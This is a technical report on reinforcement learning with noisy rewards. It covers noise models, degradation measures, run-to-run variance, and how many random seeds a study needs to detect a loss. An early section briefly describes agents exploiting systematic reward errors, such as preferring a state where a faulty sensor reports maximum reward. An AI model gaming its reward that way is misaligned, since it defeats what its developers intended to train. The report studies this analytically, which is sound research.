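# Random seeds and statistical power in studies of reinforcement learning under noisy rewards

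## What a claim of robustness to reward noise says

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. The agent acts on an *environment*, such as a simulated robot, a video game or a list of mathematics questions. At each time step the agent takes an *action*, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, and moves to a new state, which the agent observes. François-Lavet, Henderson and colleagues (2018) describe this cycle formally in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with later ones discounted, and training aims to find the policy with the highest expected return. Many tasks come in episodes, which end when the agent fails or time runs out.

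A *training run* starts from an untrained policy, typically a neural network with random weights, and stops after a fixed number of steps. The initial weights, the actions the agent tries while exploring, and often the environment itself all depend on chance. One number, the *seed*, initializes the random number generators for all of these, so changing only the seed changes the final score. A study with "five seeds" has five independent training runs.

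Robustness to reward noise means, loosely, that an agent still learns its task when some of its rewards are wrong. Real rewards are often wrong because sensors misread, human teachers disagree, and the programs that check a language model's answers reject correct ones in an unexpected format. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) formalized the problem by separating the true reward from the one the agent observes. In experiments, researchers usually take a task whose true reward, or *clean reward*, they know, corrupt it during training so that the agent learns from an *observed reward*, and then score the trained policy on the clean reward.

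Noise here means only random corruption. It excludes cases like Everitt and colleagues' leading example, in which an agent comes to prefer a state where a faulty sensor reports the maximum reward although the true reward is small. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of language-model training, calls an error systematic when it depends on some property of the response, such as a keyword, and random when it depends only on the true reward. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones. In the survey, random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can exploit may end in collapse. A method's tolerance of random errors is therefore weak evidence that it tolerates exploitable ones.

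### Three kinds of reward noise

*Zero-mean additive noise* is the mildest kind. In *Reward Estimation for Variance Reduction in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2018) perturbed each reward by adding a random draw from a normal distribution centred on zero. If the clean reward is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent may see 2.7 on one step and 1.1 on the next, but the average stays at 2.

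In the same paper, *random replacement* swapped each reward, with probability ε, for a uniform draw between −1 and 1. With ε = 0.3, a clean reward of 2 averages 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. All average rewards shrink by the same factor, so the better policy still has the better average return. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, also tried replacements drawn from the task's whole range of rewards. If that range runs from 0 to 10, the clean reward of 2 averages 1.4 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9, so the noise adds a constant of 1.5 as well as shrinking the reward. The constant is harmless if every episode has the same length, but it can matter when the agent controls the length, because the agent receives the constant at every step.

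*Confusion-matrix noise* changes a reward from one permitted value to another. *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Li, 2020) describes it with a table whose rows are true values, whose columns are observed values, and whose entries are the probability of each observed value given the true one. Suppose a checker should give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but it gives 1 for 10% of wrong answers and 0 for 20% of right ones. These are the default rates in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025). Right answers then average 0.8 and wrong ones 0.1, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 0.7, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) applies the same model to an automated judge that decides from the screen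 whether the agent completed its task.

Papers usually summarise the amount of noise in one number, the *noise weight* ω, but its meaning differs between papers. Wang and colleagues build their confusion matrix as (1 − ω) times a noise-free matrix plus ω times a matrix of pure noise. With two reward values and symmetric noise, ω is the probability of a flip. Chen and colleagues cut a continuous range of rewards into intervals, and their ω is the share of rewards that the noise moves to another interval at random. Romoff and colleagues use ε in a similar way for noise that replaces the reward. At a weight of 0.3, symmetric flips leave 40% of the average difference between rewards of +1 and −1, while replacement by a draw centred on zero leaves 70% (calculated for this report, not taken from the papers).

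### When noise reverses the task

CartPole is a small control task in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The agent receives a reward of +1 at every step, and in Wang and colleagues' version an episode lasts at most 200 steps. They add noise by changing some of the +1 rewards to −1.

If the probability of a flip is 0.3, the average reward per step is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which has the right sign. A policy that balances the pole for all 200 steps collects 80 on average, and one that drops it after 10 steps collects 4. If the probability is 0.7, the average reward per step is −0.4, so the good policy collects −80 and the bad one −4. (These totals are an added calculation and ignore discounting.) The observed reward now favors ending the episode as fast as possible. More training data does not fix this, because an agent that learns the observed reward perfectly will drop the pole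 at once.

The published scores fit the arithmetic. With uncorrected rewards, Wang and colleagues report that SARSA, an older value-learning algorithm, scores 144.4 at a noise weight of 0.3 and 12.6 at 0.7. Their five algorithms score between 11.8 and 56.6 at the higher weight. The task changed when the average reward crossed zero, at a flip probability of 0.5, so the drop is not evidence that these algorithms cope badly with randomness.

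The same mechanism can make an agent look more robust than it is. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) points out that the return is almost linear in episode length when an episode ends as soon as a simulated robot falls. A constant reward of +1 per step would then be enough to teach Hopper, a one-legged robot, to hop forward, because it cannot stay up by standing still. If a constant could replace the reward, noise that keeps the average reward positive destroys little of the information the agent needs, so some of the robustness comes from the task.

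The reversal point also depends on how the algorithm uses rewards. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed language-model training in which the algorithm compares the rewards of several answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every reward has no effect. Learning depends on the gap in average reward between right and wrong answers, which closes when the rates of rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones add up to 1. Below 1, the model learns, though more slowly as noise grows; at 1, it drifts; above 1, it increasingly produces wrong answers. If a checker rejects 70% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the gap is 0.3, and in this analysis the model still learns. The same 70% rate reverses the goal in CartPole, because the agent can escape the negative average reward by ending the episode early.

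### Measuring the loss

The natural measure of harm is *degradation*, the fraction of clean-trained performance that noise takes away:

degradation = 1 − J(noisy) / J(clean)

J is the mean score, measured on clean rewards, of agents trained in the condition in brackets. A drop in J from 200 to 150 is a degradation of 25%.

The formula assumes that scores are positive and that zero means "nothing learned". Several standard tasks break this assumption, as shown by the degradations calculated here from Chen and colleagues' scores for uncorrected agents trained with PPO, a common policy-learning algorithm. In Reacher, where a simulated arm moves to a target and scores are negative, PPO averaged −4.9 after clean training and −10.1 under Gaussian noise. The formula gives a degradation of −106%, which would normally mean a large gain, but the score became about twice as bad. In HalfCheetah, a running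 robot, PPO scored 2621.2 after clean training and −99.3 under one heavy noise setting, so the degradation is 104% because the noisy score is below zero. In Hopper, the degradation is negative because PPO scored higher under Gaussian noise (2699.2) than after clean training (2122.6). The formula works there, but it is unclear whether noise helped or the clean runs were unlucky.

Measuring from the score of a random policy solves the problem of negative scores. The loss is then the drop in score from clean to noisy training, divided by the difference between the scores of clean training and the random policy. If a random policy scored −40 in Reacher (an assumed figure), PPO's drop of 5.2 would be 15% of the 35.1 points that clean training gained. Romoff and colleagues also use a random policy, but they divide the gain from their correction by the difference between the scores of the best uncorrected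 baseline and a random policy. When noise is heavy, that difference can become tiny, which makes the percentages very large, and their largest gain for HalfCheetah is 2,044%.

Score ceilings also hide losses from noise. In CartPole the maximum score is 200, so two agents that both reach 200 show no degradation in final score, even if noise doubled the time one of them needed to get there. A reader who sees only the final score cannot tell whether noise did no harm or the task was too easy to reveal the harm.

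### Three claims that share a name

Papers use "robust" for at least three findings, and each needs its own comparison.

One such claim is *small loss*, meaning that an ordinary agent, with no correction, does almost as well on noisy rewards as on clean ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the language model Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with rewards flipped for 40% of the questions, against 75.85% with clean rewards. That is a relative drop of 5% (calculated here). The result did not hold for Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed at 30% flips in the same study. A claim of small loss requires clean runs of the same agent, because a score of 72% alone doesn't show how much more the model could have learned without the noise.

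Another claim is *gain from correction*, which means that under the same noise, an agent with some remedy beats an agent without it. Wang and colleagues use a surrogate reward, which they compute from the confusion matrix so that its average equals the clean reward. They report that it raised PPO's average score on five Atari games by 84.6% at a noise weight of 0.1. Testing this claim requires only the two noisy conditions, with and without the remedy, and the claim can hold even if the noise still does heavy damage. If clean training scores 100, noisy training 20 and corrected training 40, the correction has doubled the score, but the agent is still 60% below its clean score. Wang and colleagues' table for the five games has rows for noisy and corrected rewards but none for clean ones, so readers cannot tell from it how much damage remained.

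The most ambitious claim is *parity with clean training*, which means that the corrected agent performs at least as well as an agent trained without noise. Wang and colleagues also make this claim, having found performance comparable to training on true rewards and in some cases better. They conjecture that adding noise and then removing its bias gives the agent extra exploration. A study needs clean runs to support a claim of parity, because they are the standard the corrected agent has to meet.

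A claim of "better than clean" needs two clean baselines, one without the correction and one with it. Chen and colleagues report both. Their method, which replaces each observed reward with a learned model's estimate, scored 2822.9 in Hopper under Gaussian noise. That score is 33% above PPO on clean rewards, but 2.5% above the same method on clean rewards, which scored 2753.7 (both percentages were calculated for this report). A reader who saw only the PPO baseline might attribute to the noise an improvement that the method produces without it.

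*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* compares an untrained model, clean training, uncorrected noisy training and two corrections, with five seeds. The untrained model's score serves as a sensible zero point for the degradation formula. This design can support any of the three claims if five seeds are enough to tell the conditions apart.

### Reading the gap between two sets of runs

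Suppose five clean runs in CartPole end at 120, 170, 180, 180 and 200, and five noisy runs at 110, 130, 130, 140 and 190. These scores are invented, and all the statistics below are calculated from them. The means are 170 and 140, so the noisy mean is 18% lower.

The *standard deviation* describes how far single runs scatter around their mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the sum of the runs' squared distances from the mean divided by the number of runs minus one. In both groups it is 30 points. The *standard error* describes how far the mean is likely to be off, and it equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs. With five runs, that is 30/√5, or 13.4 points. More seeds shrink the standard error but don't reduce the scatter between runs. A "±" in a results table can stand for either, and with 50 seeds the standard deviation is about seven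 times the standard error.

The gap between the two means is 30 points, with a standard error of 19. A 95% *confidence interval* is a range built by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For this gap it runs from −14 to 74, so the data fit a slight benefit from noise and also a loss of more than 40%. The *p-value* is the probability of a gap at least this large, in either direction, if noise made no difference at all. Here it is 0.15. By the usual convention researchers report a difference when p is below 0.05, and this study would report none. (The interval and the p-value come from a t-test, which assumes roughly bell-shaped scores.)

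A *false positive* is a reported difference where none exists, and the 0.05 threshold holds its rate to 5% per comparison. A *false negative* is a real difference that the study fails to detect. In the literature on answer checkers, the same terms refer instead to wrong answers that earn a reward and right answers that do not. *Power* is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size, or one minus the false-negative rate. If noise truly reduced performance by 30 points and runs had a standard deviation of 30 points, a study with five seeds per condition would have a power of about 29%, so roughly seven in ten such studies would miss the loss. With that standard deviation, p falls below 0.05 only when the observed gap exceeds 44 points, so most studies that did detect the loss would overstate it.

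These errors affect the three claims differently. A high p-value is poor support for a claim of small loss, because a study with few seeds produces high p-values whether or not noise does harm. Showing that the loss is small requires a different kind of test, with the largest tolerable loss fixed in advance. A gain from correction is easier to establish when the uncorrected agent has collapsed, since the gap may then be several times the scatter. A claim of parity "in some cases" is risky because, among twenty comparisons with no real difference, one on average will cross the 0.05 threshold by chance. Unless they state otherwise, Wang and colleagues trained only three policies per game and algorithm.

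## How much identical training runs differ, and what reward noise adds

Two training runs with the same code and the same seed should match exactly. In *GzDRL* (2026), which describes a training system for simulated robots, five runs of a hovering task with one seed produced identical networks, and each scored 18.43. Five runs with different seeds averaged 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27. The *coefficient of variation* (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 7%. On some standard tasks, this coefficient is several times larger.

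### Five runs against five more

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained the running robot HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed. They used TRPO, a forerunner of PPO that limits how far each update can move the policy. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average score over training. The two curves were far apart, and the authors report t = −9.09 (the gap between the two means divided by its standard error) and p = 0.0016. If the curves had been labeled as two different algorithms, a reader would have concluded that one was better.

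According to the figure's caption, that p-value comes from averaging t-tests across the whole of training, not from one test on the final scores. The reported numbers are consistent with this, because a single test comparing five scores with five others and giving t = −9.09 would have a p-value near 0.00002 (an added calculation). Averaging over many points on a learning curve adds little evidence, because there are still only ten independent runs and a run that is ahead halfway through often stays ahead.

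The choice of split also matters. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways. If the grouping is random, the most lopsided split, with the five best runs in one group, has a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%. That is five times the reported p-value of 0.0016, so the p-value cannot be the probability of dividing these ten runs so unevenly. A researcher who tried all 126 splits would expect about six to fall below the 0.05 threshold. An earlier paper, *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017), tested whether averaging runs at random could produce significantly different curves. It found large differences between averages of five runs, both for TRPO and for DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as motor forces. These experiments show that results from five runs can be badly misleading, but they don't measure how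 often this happens.

In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two groups of runs of the same DDPG code on HalfCheetah, with five seeds per group, and found a significant difference with two statistical methods. They scored each run by its average over the last 100 test episodes. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, gave p = 0.031. A 95% interval from bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs, put the difference between 259 and 1564 points.

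A test with a 5% threshold should find a difference between two groups of identical training runs about 5% of the time. Colas and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing two groups at random from 42 runs of one DDPG variant. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test found a difference slightly more than 5% of the time, and the bootstrap about 10%. A single planned t-test on five seeds therefore came close to the intended false-positive rate, at least for this algorithm and task. Unplanned choices can push the rate much higher, and Henderson and colleagues cite papers that reported only the best few of their runs.

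### The size and shape of the spread

Henderson and colleagues also published final scores for several algorithms and codebases, each from five runs. They give standard errors, which we multiplied by √5 to get the standard deviations in the table below.

| Algorithm and code | HalfCheetah: mean (standard deviation) | Hopper: mean (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, OpenAI Baselines | 2201 (722) | 2790 (139) |
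| TRPO, original code | 1939 (313) | 2674 (508) |
| TRPO, rllab | 834 (709) | 1303 (199) |
| TRPO, OpenAI Baselines | 205 (572) | 2828 (157) |
| DDPG, OpenAI Baselines | 4198 (1355) | 1632 (1026) |
| DDPG, rllabplusplus | 2771 (1196) | 593 (347) |
| DDPG, rllab | 1573 (861) | 749 (606) |

PPO's coefficient of variation is 33% on HalfCheetah and 5% on Hopper, so the spread on one task is a poor guide to the spread on another. The coefficient is not meaningful for TRPO in the OpenAI code on HalfCheetah, where it would be 279%, because scores on that task can be negative and the mean is close to zero.

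Five runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. If scores are bell-shaped, the 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one (calculated for this report). In *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, the confidence interval on two tasks was wider with 20 seeds than with three, although more seeds should narrow it. The first three runs happened to have similar scores, and the next 17 varied more.

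Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) used much larger samples in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They ran PPO and SAC, another algorithm for continuous control, 100 times each on 59 tasks. On 48 of those tasks they also ran TD-MPC, which plans with a learned model of the environment. They measured spread as the distance between the 5th and 95th percentiles, as a share of the possible range of scores. Late in training, the spread averaged 33% for PPO, 25% for SAC and 11% for TD-MPC. These averages cover only 21 tasks. They exclude tasks on which even the good runs of at least one algorithm scored under 200 out of 1000, because runs that all fail have similar scores and so look consistent.

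The distributions were often far from bell-shaped. Only about 32% showed no significant evidence against normality in a standard test, and the rest included skewed and two-peaked shapes. On the pendulum-swingup task, 30% of the PPO runs failed and formed a separate peak near zero, outside one standard deviation of the mean. Such failures are *collapsed runs*, which end near the score of an untrained agent, and here they occurred without any reward noise.

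When scores have two peaks, the mean may not represent any individual run. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows an algorithm with an average return of about −425, although most of its agents get about −450 and a few get −250. Small samples can also miss a peak. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) estimated score distributions from 250 runs of DQN, a value-learning algorithm. It reports that a study with three seeds on the Lunar Lander task would most likely give the mean of the successful runs and miss the long tail of bad ones. If 30% of runs collapse, all three seeds in a three-seed study will succeed 34% of the time, and all five in a five-seed study 17% of the time (calculated for this report).

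### The same algorithm in different code

Changing the codebase can affect scores more than changing the seed. In the table above, TRPO's average score on HalfCheetah is 1939, 834 or 205 depending on the codebase, although Henderson and colleagues used the same settings for all three.

Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*. They trained five public implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games, with matching settings and five runs per game. Three implementations beat a professional human player in 50% of their runs and the other two in less than 15%, a gap the researchers attribute to critical bugs.

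Even the three good implementations differed significantly in nine games. With 56 tests at the 0.05 level, about three significant differences would be expected by chance, and four of the nine remain significant at a threshold 56 times stricter (both calculations are added here, not taken from the paper). Hundal and colleagues traced part of the difference to the maximum episode length, which was longer in OpenAI's code. After they set the same limit everywhere, that code's average score in Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, and three of the nine differences were no longer significant.

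They also repeated three experiments from *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* with a different DDPG implementation, and two of the three conclusions changed. Seeds may explain part of this, because the original paper had found that averages of five runs do not reliably repeat. Either way, a study that compares runs with noisy rewards to noise-free scores from someone else's code cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the code.

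### Why more test episodes cannot replace more seeds

A run's score depends on chance twice. Training with different seeds produces different policies, and a finished policy scores differently from one test episode to the next. If a researcher tests each policy on K independent episodes, the variance of a run's score is

σ²(train) + σ²(episode)/K

Here σ(train) is the standard deviation of the policies' true average scores, and σ(episode) is the standard deviation of one policy's scores across episodes. The variance of the mean over n runs is this sum divided by n. Adding runs shrinks both terms of that variance, but adding test episodes per run shrinks only the second.

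Suppose, for illustration, that σ(train) is 30 points and σ(episode) is 60. Five runs with 10 test episodes each give a standard error of 15.9 points. Using 100 episodes per run reduces it to 13.7, and adding more episodes cannot reduce it below 13.4. Ten runs with only 10 episodes each reduce it to 11.2. Treating the 500 episodes from five runs as 500 independent results would wrongly give a standard error of 3.0, less than a quarter of the correct 13.7.

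Clary, Tosch and colleagues (2019), in *Let's Play Again*, show that the balance between variation across seeds and variation across test episodes depends on the game and the algorithm. They trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and tested every trained policy for 100 episodes. In Seaquest, the ten policies trained with ACKTR had similar score distributions, so testing each policy for only a few episodes would have made differences between episodes look like differences between seeds. In Space Invaders, the seeds did matter, because PPO's scores had two peaks when all ten policies were pooled but not within individual policies.

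In Q\*bert, individual policies trained with A2C, a policy-learning algorithm, had score distributions with two peaks, and the overall mean of 2425 was among the scores they reached least often. In Breakout, PPO's mean score was 209.3, with a standard error of 3.2. If that standard error treats all 1,000 games as independent, it measures the uncertainty in the mean score of these ten policies but not how much another ten might differ.

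The same distinction applies to language models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training them with reinforcement learning, reports a run-to-run standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. It warns that only this spread can justify the choice of how many seeds to use. The variation between successive steps of one run and the uncertainty from a finite set of test questions are different quantities from the spread between runs, even if they happen to be the same size.

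### What reward noise can add

Reward noise adds another source of randomness to each run and directly affects the training updates. Many algorithms learn to predict returns by moving each prediction towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted prediction for the next state. Romoff and colleagues show that the variance of the reward is one term in the variance of this target, so independent noise with variance σ² adds σ² to the variance of every target. Algorithms that sum rewards over many steps accumulate more noise. With a discount factor of 0.99, the noise in a long discounted return has a standard deviation about seven times that of the noise in one reward (calculated for this report).

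Romoff and colleagues replaced the sampled reward with a learned estimate. In the simplest case, where the estimate is an average of N past rewards, the reward's contribution to the variance falls by a factor of N. In robot tasks, they found that the method reduced the target's variance by an average of 60% under Gaussian noise and 77% under random replacement. These figures measure variance within a run, not how far apart runs end up. Millions of updates may average the noise out, or a few bad updates early on may leave the policy in a state it cannot recover from.

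In the second case, noise raises the share of collapsed runs. Romoff and colleagues' Atari scores are consistent with this. In Pong, where a random policy scores −20.7, A2C averaged 9.95 with clean rewards. Its average fell to 0.07 with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, to −14.63 at 0.2 and to −20.46 at 0.3. But each average is over three runs and is reported without any measure of spread. The −14.63 could come from three mediocre runs, or from two collapsed runs and one that scored about −2.5, and these problems would need different remedies.

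Scores can vary most across runs when only some of the runs collapse. Suppose successful runs average 180 and collapsed runs average 20, each group with a standard deviation of 10 (invented values). The overall standard deviation is 10 if no run collapses, 74 if 30% collapse, and 81, its peak, if 50% collapse. It returns to 10 if the noise is so heavy that every run collapses. The spread is then widest at moderate noise levels, where researchers are most likely to look for the point at which an algorithm starts to fail.

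*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) reports a run distribution of this kind. In its hardest setting, 40% of runs clustered around 0.09 and 60% around 0.80. The paper says a statistical test rejects a single peak, but with ten seeds that test gave p = 0.07, which misses the usual threshold. A second method, which compares models with one and two peaks, favored two.

Unequal spread also affects the comparison between clean and noisy runs. If five clean runs have a standard deviation of 10 and five noisy runs have a standard deviation of 74, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the noisy group. The standard deviation of clean runs is therefore a poor guide to how many noisy runs a study needs. The choice of test matters too. In this example, the threshold for a significant difference is a t of 2.3 in an ordinary t-test, which assumes equal spreads, and about 2.7 in Welch's test (calculated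 for this report).

Few studies have measured how run-to-run spread changes with the level of reward noise. One exception is *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of small artificial tasks, which plots final scores against noise level with error bars of one standard deviation. It finds that algorithms still learn when the noise has a standard deviation of 1 on a reward scale of 1. *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards* (2021) has a more typical design, with three noise levels and five runs per game. With five runs per level, one standard deviation must be about 3.1 times the other for a standard test to show a difference in spread. With 100 runs per level, a ratio of 1.2 is enough. Both ratios were calculated for this report and assume that scores follow a bell curve. Tanaka and Mahmood had 100 runs per task, but they did not vary reward noise.

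The evidence on episode-to-episode spread is better. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2024), in *Beyond Expected Return*, trained ten policies per condition and ran each for 256 episodes. They measured spread as the median distance from the median score. For SAC on Ant, a four-legged robot, the spread was 1.7 when only the starting positions were random and 78.3 when reward noise was added. The test scores also included the reward noise, so some of the increase could be measurement noise.

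Noise in the test scores seems to explain little of SAC's increase. Evolution strategies, which search by perturbing the policy's weights, had a spread of 0.31 without reward noise and 0.34 with it. If both methods faced the same noise in episodes of similar length, that noise can explain less than one point of SAC's increase, and the rest would have to come from less consistent behavior. Reward noise can therefore raise σ(episode) as well as σ(train), so noisy runs may need more test episodes than clean ones.

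### The noise matrix as a second random factor

Some experiments with confusion-matrix noise draw the matrix itself at random, and two matrices with the same noise weight can do very different amounts of damage. In an invented example, a task has rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the noise weight is 0.4. If the noise swaps 0 and 1, the three rewards average 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0, so the gap between the best and worst is 1.6. If it swaps 0 and 2, they average 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, and the gap is only 0.4.

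A researcher who trains n seeds on each of m randomly drawn matrices obtains a mean score with variance

σ²(matrix)/m + σ²(seed)/(mn)

The first term measures how much the average score differs between matrices, and only more matrices can reduce it. The second term covers the differences between runs on the same matrix. Suppose σ(matrix) is 20 and σ(seed) is 30, and the budget allows 20 runs. The results are added calculations:

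| Design | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|
| 1 matrix, 20 seeds | 21.1 |
| 4 matrices, 5 seeds each | 12.0 |
| 20 matrices, 1 seed each | 8.1 |

With one matrix, the researcher would see only the scatter between seeds and report a standard error of 30/√20, or 6.7. That figure is correct for a claim about this matrix, but it is less than a third of the true standard error for a claim about random matrices with this noise weight, and more seeds would make the estimate look even more precise. Twenty matrices with one seed each give the most precise mean, but separating the two sources of variance requires at least two seeds on some of the matrices.

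*Teach it to stop, not just to click* used this kind of design to study another factor, the sample of training data. In each of three settings, it combined three independent draws of data with eight training seeds. The seed alone accounted for at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the data draw and from a remainder that differed from run to run. Three draws give only a rough estimate of the variance between draws, but that variance can't be estimated at all from a single draw, even with eight seeds.

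How much the matrix matters also depends on the comparison. A study of a correction can train the corrected and uncorrected agents on the same matrices, so any effect of the matrices that they share cancels out of the difference. Clean runs have no matrix, so when noisy training is compared with clean training, the full variance between matrices remains in the estimated loss.

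## How many seeds detect a given loss

The number of seeds a study needs depends on the size of the loss it should detect, the spread between runs and the error rates the researcher accepts. Figures in this section without a named source were calculated for this report. Unless otherwise stated, they assume normally distributed scores, equal spread in both groups of runs, a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power.

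### The power formula

Suppose a study has two arms, one with n agents trained on clean rewards and the other with n agents trained on noisy rewards. If single runs in each arm have a standard deviation of σ, the gap between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). The observed gap is statistically significant in a two-sided 5% test when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

If noise truly costs δ points, repeated studies will give gaps scattered around δ. On a bell curve, 80% of the values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. For 80% of the studies to cross the threshold, δ must therefore sit 0.84 standard errors above it, at 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving for n gives

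n = 2(z(1−α/2) + z(power))² (σ/δ)²

Here α is the significance level, and z(p) is the value below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For a 5% level and 80% power, the formula becomes n = 15.7/d², where d = δ/σ is the *standardized effect*. Detecting a loss half as large takes four times as many seeds. Raising the power to 90% increases the 15.7 to 21.0.

For scores with a true zero, d is the percentage loss divided by the coefficient of variation. If a task's coefficient of variation is 40%, a 20% loss has a d of 0.5, and detecting it takes about 63 seeds per arm.

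The formula treats σ as known, but the researcher estimates it from the same few runs, which raises the significance threshold. With five seeds per arm, the gap must exceed 2.31 estimated standard errors, not 1.96. An exact calculation uses the *noncentral t distribution*, which describes how the t statistic varies when a real difference exists. For moderate effects, the correction adds about one seed per arm, so a d of 1 needs 17 seeds, where the formula gives 15.7. The correction matters more for large effects. With a d of 2, the formula gives four seeds and the exact calculation gives six.

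When the arms have different spreads, Welch's test divides the difference in means by √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂), where s₁ and s₂ are the observed standard deviations and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of seeds. A fixed number of runs gives the most power when each arm's share is proportional to its standard deviation. In the earlier invented example, clean runs averaged 180 with a standard deviation of 10. A noise level that makes 30% of runs collapse lowers the mean to 132 and raises the standard deviation to 74. Detecting this loss with equal arms would take about 19 seeds each, or 38 runs in total, while three clean and 21 noisy runs would give the same power with 24.

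Three clean runs are too few, because they would probably not reveal that clean training also collapses now and then. Ten clean and 20 noisy runs use less compute than equal arms and still give some protection against missing those collapses. However, if one clean arm serves as the baseline for several noise levels, it should have more seeds than each noisy arm, because every comparison uses it. With four noise levels and equal spreads, it should have about twice as many.

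### A pilot study with five seeds

Colas and colleagues worked through a power calculation for comparing two variants of DDPG on HalfCheetah. One variant explores by adding noise to its actions, and the other by adding noise to its network weights. This noise is not added to the reward, but the same calculation applies when comparing clean and noisy rewards.

A pilot with five seeds per variant gave means of 3523 and 4905, with standard deviations of 1341 and 990. The difference of 1382 points was not significant (Welch's test, p = 0.1). For a true difference of that size, the researchers estimated a false-negative rate of 0.51 with five seeds and 0.19 with ten, so they chose ten.

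Those rates are for a *one-sided* test, which looks for a difference in only one direction and applies the whole 5% false-positive rate to it. The pilot's gap is 1.85 standard errors, just below the one-sided threshold of about 1.88 for five seeds, so roughly half of all studies would fall short of the threshold. Colas and colleagues approximate the distribution of t by shifting an ordinary t curve sideways. The noncentral t distribution gives almost the same one-sided rates, 0.49 and 0.19.

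With five seeds, a two-sided test has a threshold of about 2.34 and a false-negative rate of 0.64. The rate falls to 0.31 with ten seeds, and getting it below 0.2 takes 13 seeds per variant. The pilot's p-value of 0.1 is two-sided, so a reader who combines it with the published rates will overestimate the study's power.

A one-sided test for degradation is justified if the researcher chose the direction before seeing any scores and would treat an apparent benefit from noise the same way as no difference. An engineer who only wants to know whether a noisy sensor harms training can meet both conditions. The second condition excludes researchers who would publish a finding that noise helped, and such findings do appear in this literature. A one-sided test is also unsuitable for comparing corrected and uncorrected agents, because a correction can make learning worse. Where the test is appropriate,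 it lowers the 15.7 in the formula to 12.4, which reduces the number of seeds needed by about a fifth.

With ten seeds per variant, Colas and colleagues found means of 3690 and 5323 and a significant difference. They report p = 0.0037, but a two-sided Welch's test on their published means and standard deviations gives 0.011. The standard deviations were 1086 and 1454, respectively, so the variant with the larger standard deviation in the pilot had the smaller one in this larger sample. A researcher who had used the pilot to decide which variant should get more seeds would have chosen the wrong one.

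### The smallest loss a study can detect

The first DDPG variant had a coefficient of variation of 0.38. If clean and noisy training both had that spread, a study would need about 228 seeds per arm to detect a loss of 10%, 58 to detect a loss of 20% and 11 to detect a loss of 50%.

Most researchers start from the number of runs they can do, so it is often more useful to calculate the *minimum detectable loss* for that number. This is the smallest degradation that a study would detect with 80% power. The table gives it for three coefficients of variation, calculated with the noncentral t distribution.

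| Seeds per arm | Coefficient 0.1 | Coefficient 0.3 | Coefficient 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31% | 92% | over 100% |
| 5 | 20% | 61% | over 100% |
| 10 | 13% | 40% | 66% |
| 20 | 9% | 27% | 45% |
| 50 | 6% | 17% | 28% |

In the earlier table of published scores, PPO's coefficient was 0.05 on Hopper and 0.33 on HalfCheetah. With three seeds and a coefficient of 0.3, a study can reliably detect only a near-total failure to learn. The simple formula gives 69% for that entry, so the small-sample correction is needed here.

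Small numbers of seeds are common. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) surveyed the deep reinforcement learning papers at the ICML 2022 conference. Of the 18 that used tasks from MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind HalfCheetah and Hopper, 11 used three to five runs per algorithm and only three used more than ten. If such a study compares clean and noisy training on a task with a coefficient of variation of 0.3 and finds "no significant degradation", the true loss could easily be 40%, because a test with five seeds would miss a loss of that size more than half the time.

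The entries also depend on how noise changes the standard deviation between runs. With ten seeds per arm and a clean coefficient of variation of 0.3, the minimum detectable loss is 40% if the clean and noisy runs have the same standard deviation. It rises to 64% if the noisy runs have twice the standard deviation of the clean ones, and falls to 32% if they have half, perhaps because noise keeps every run near the same low score.

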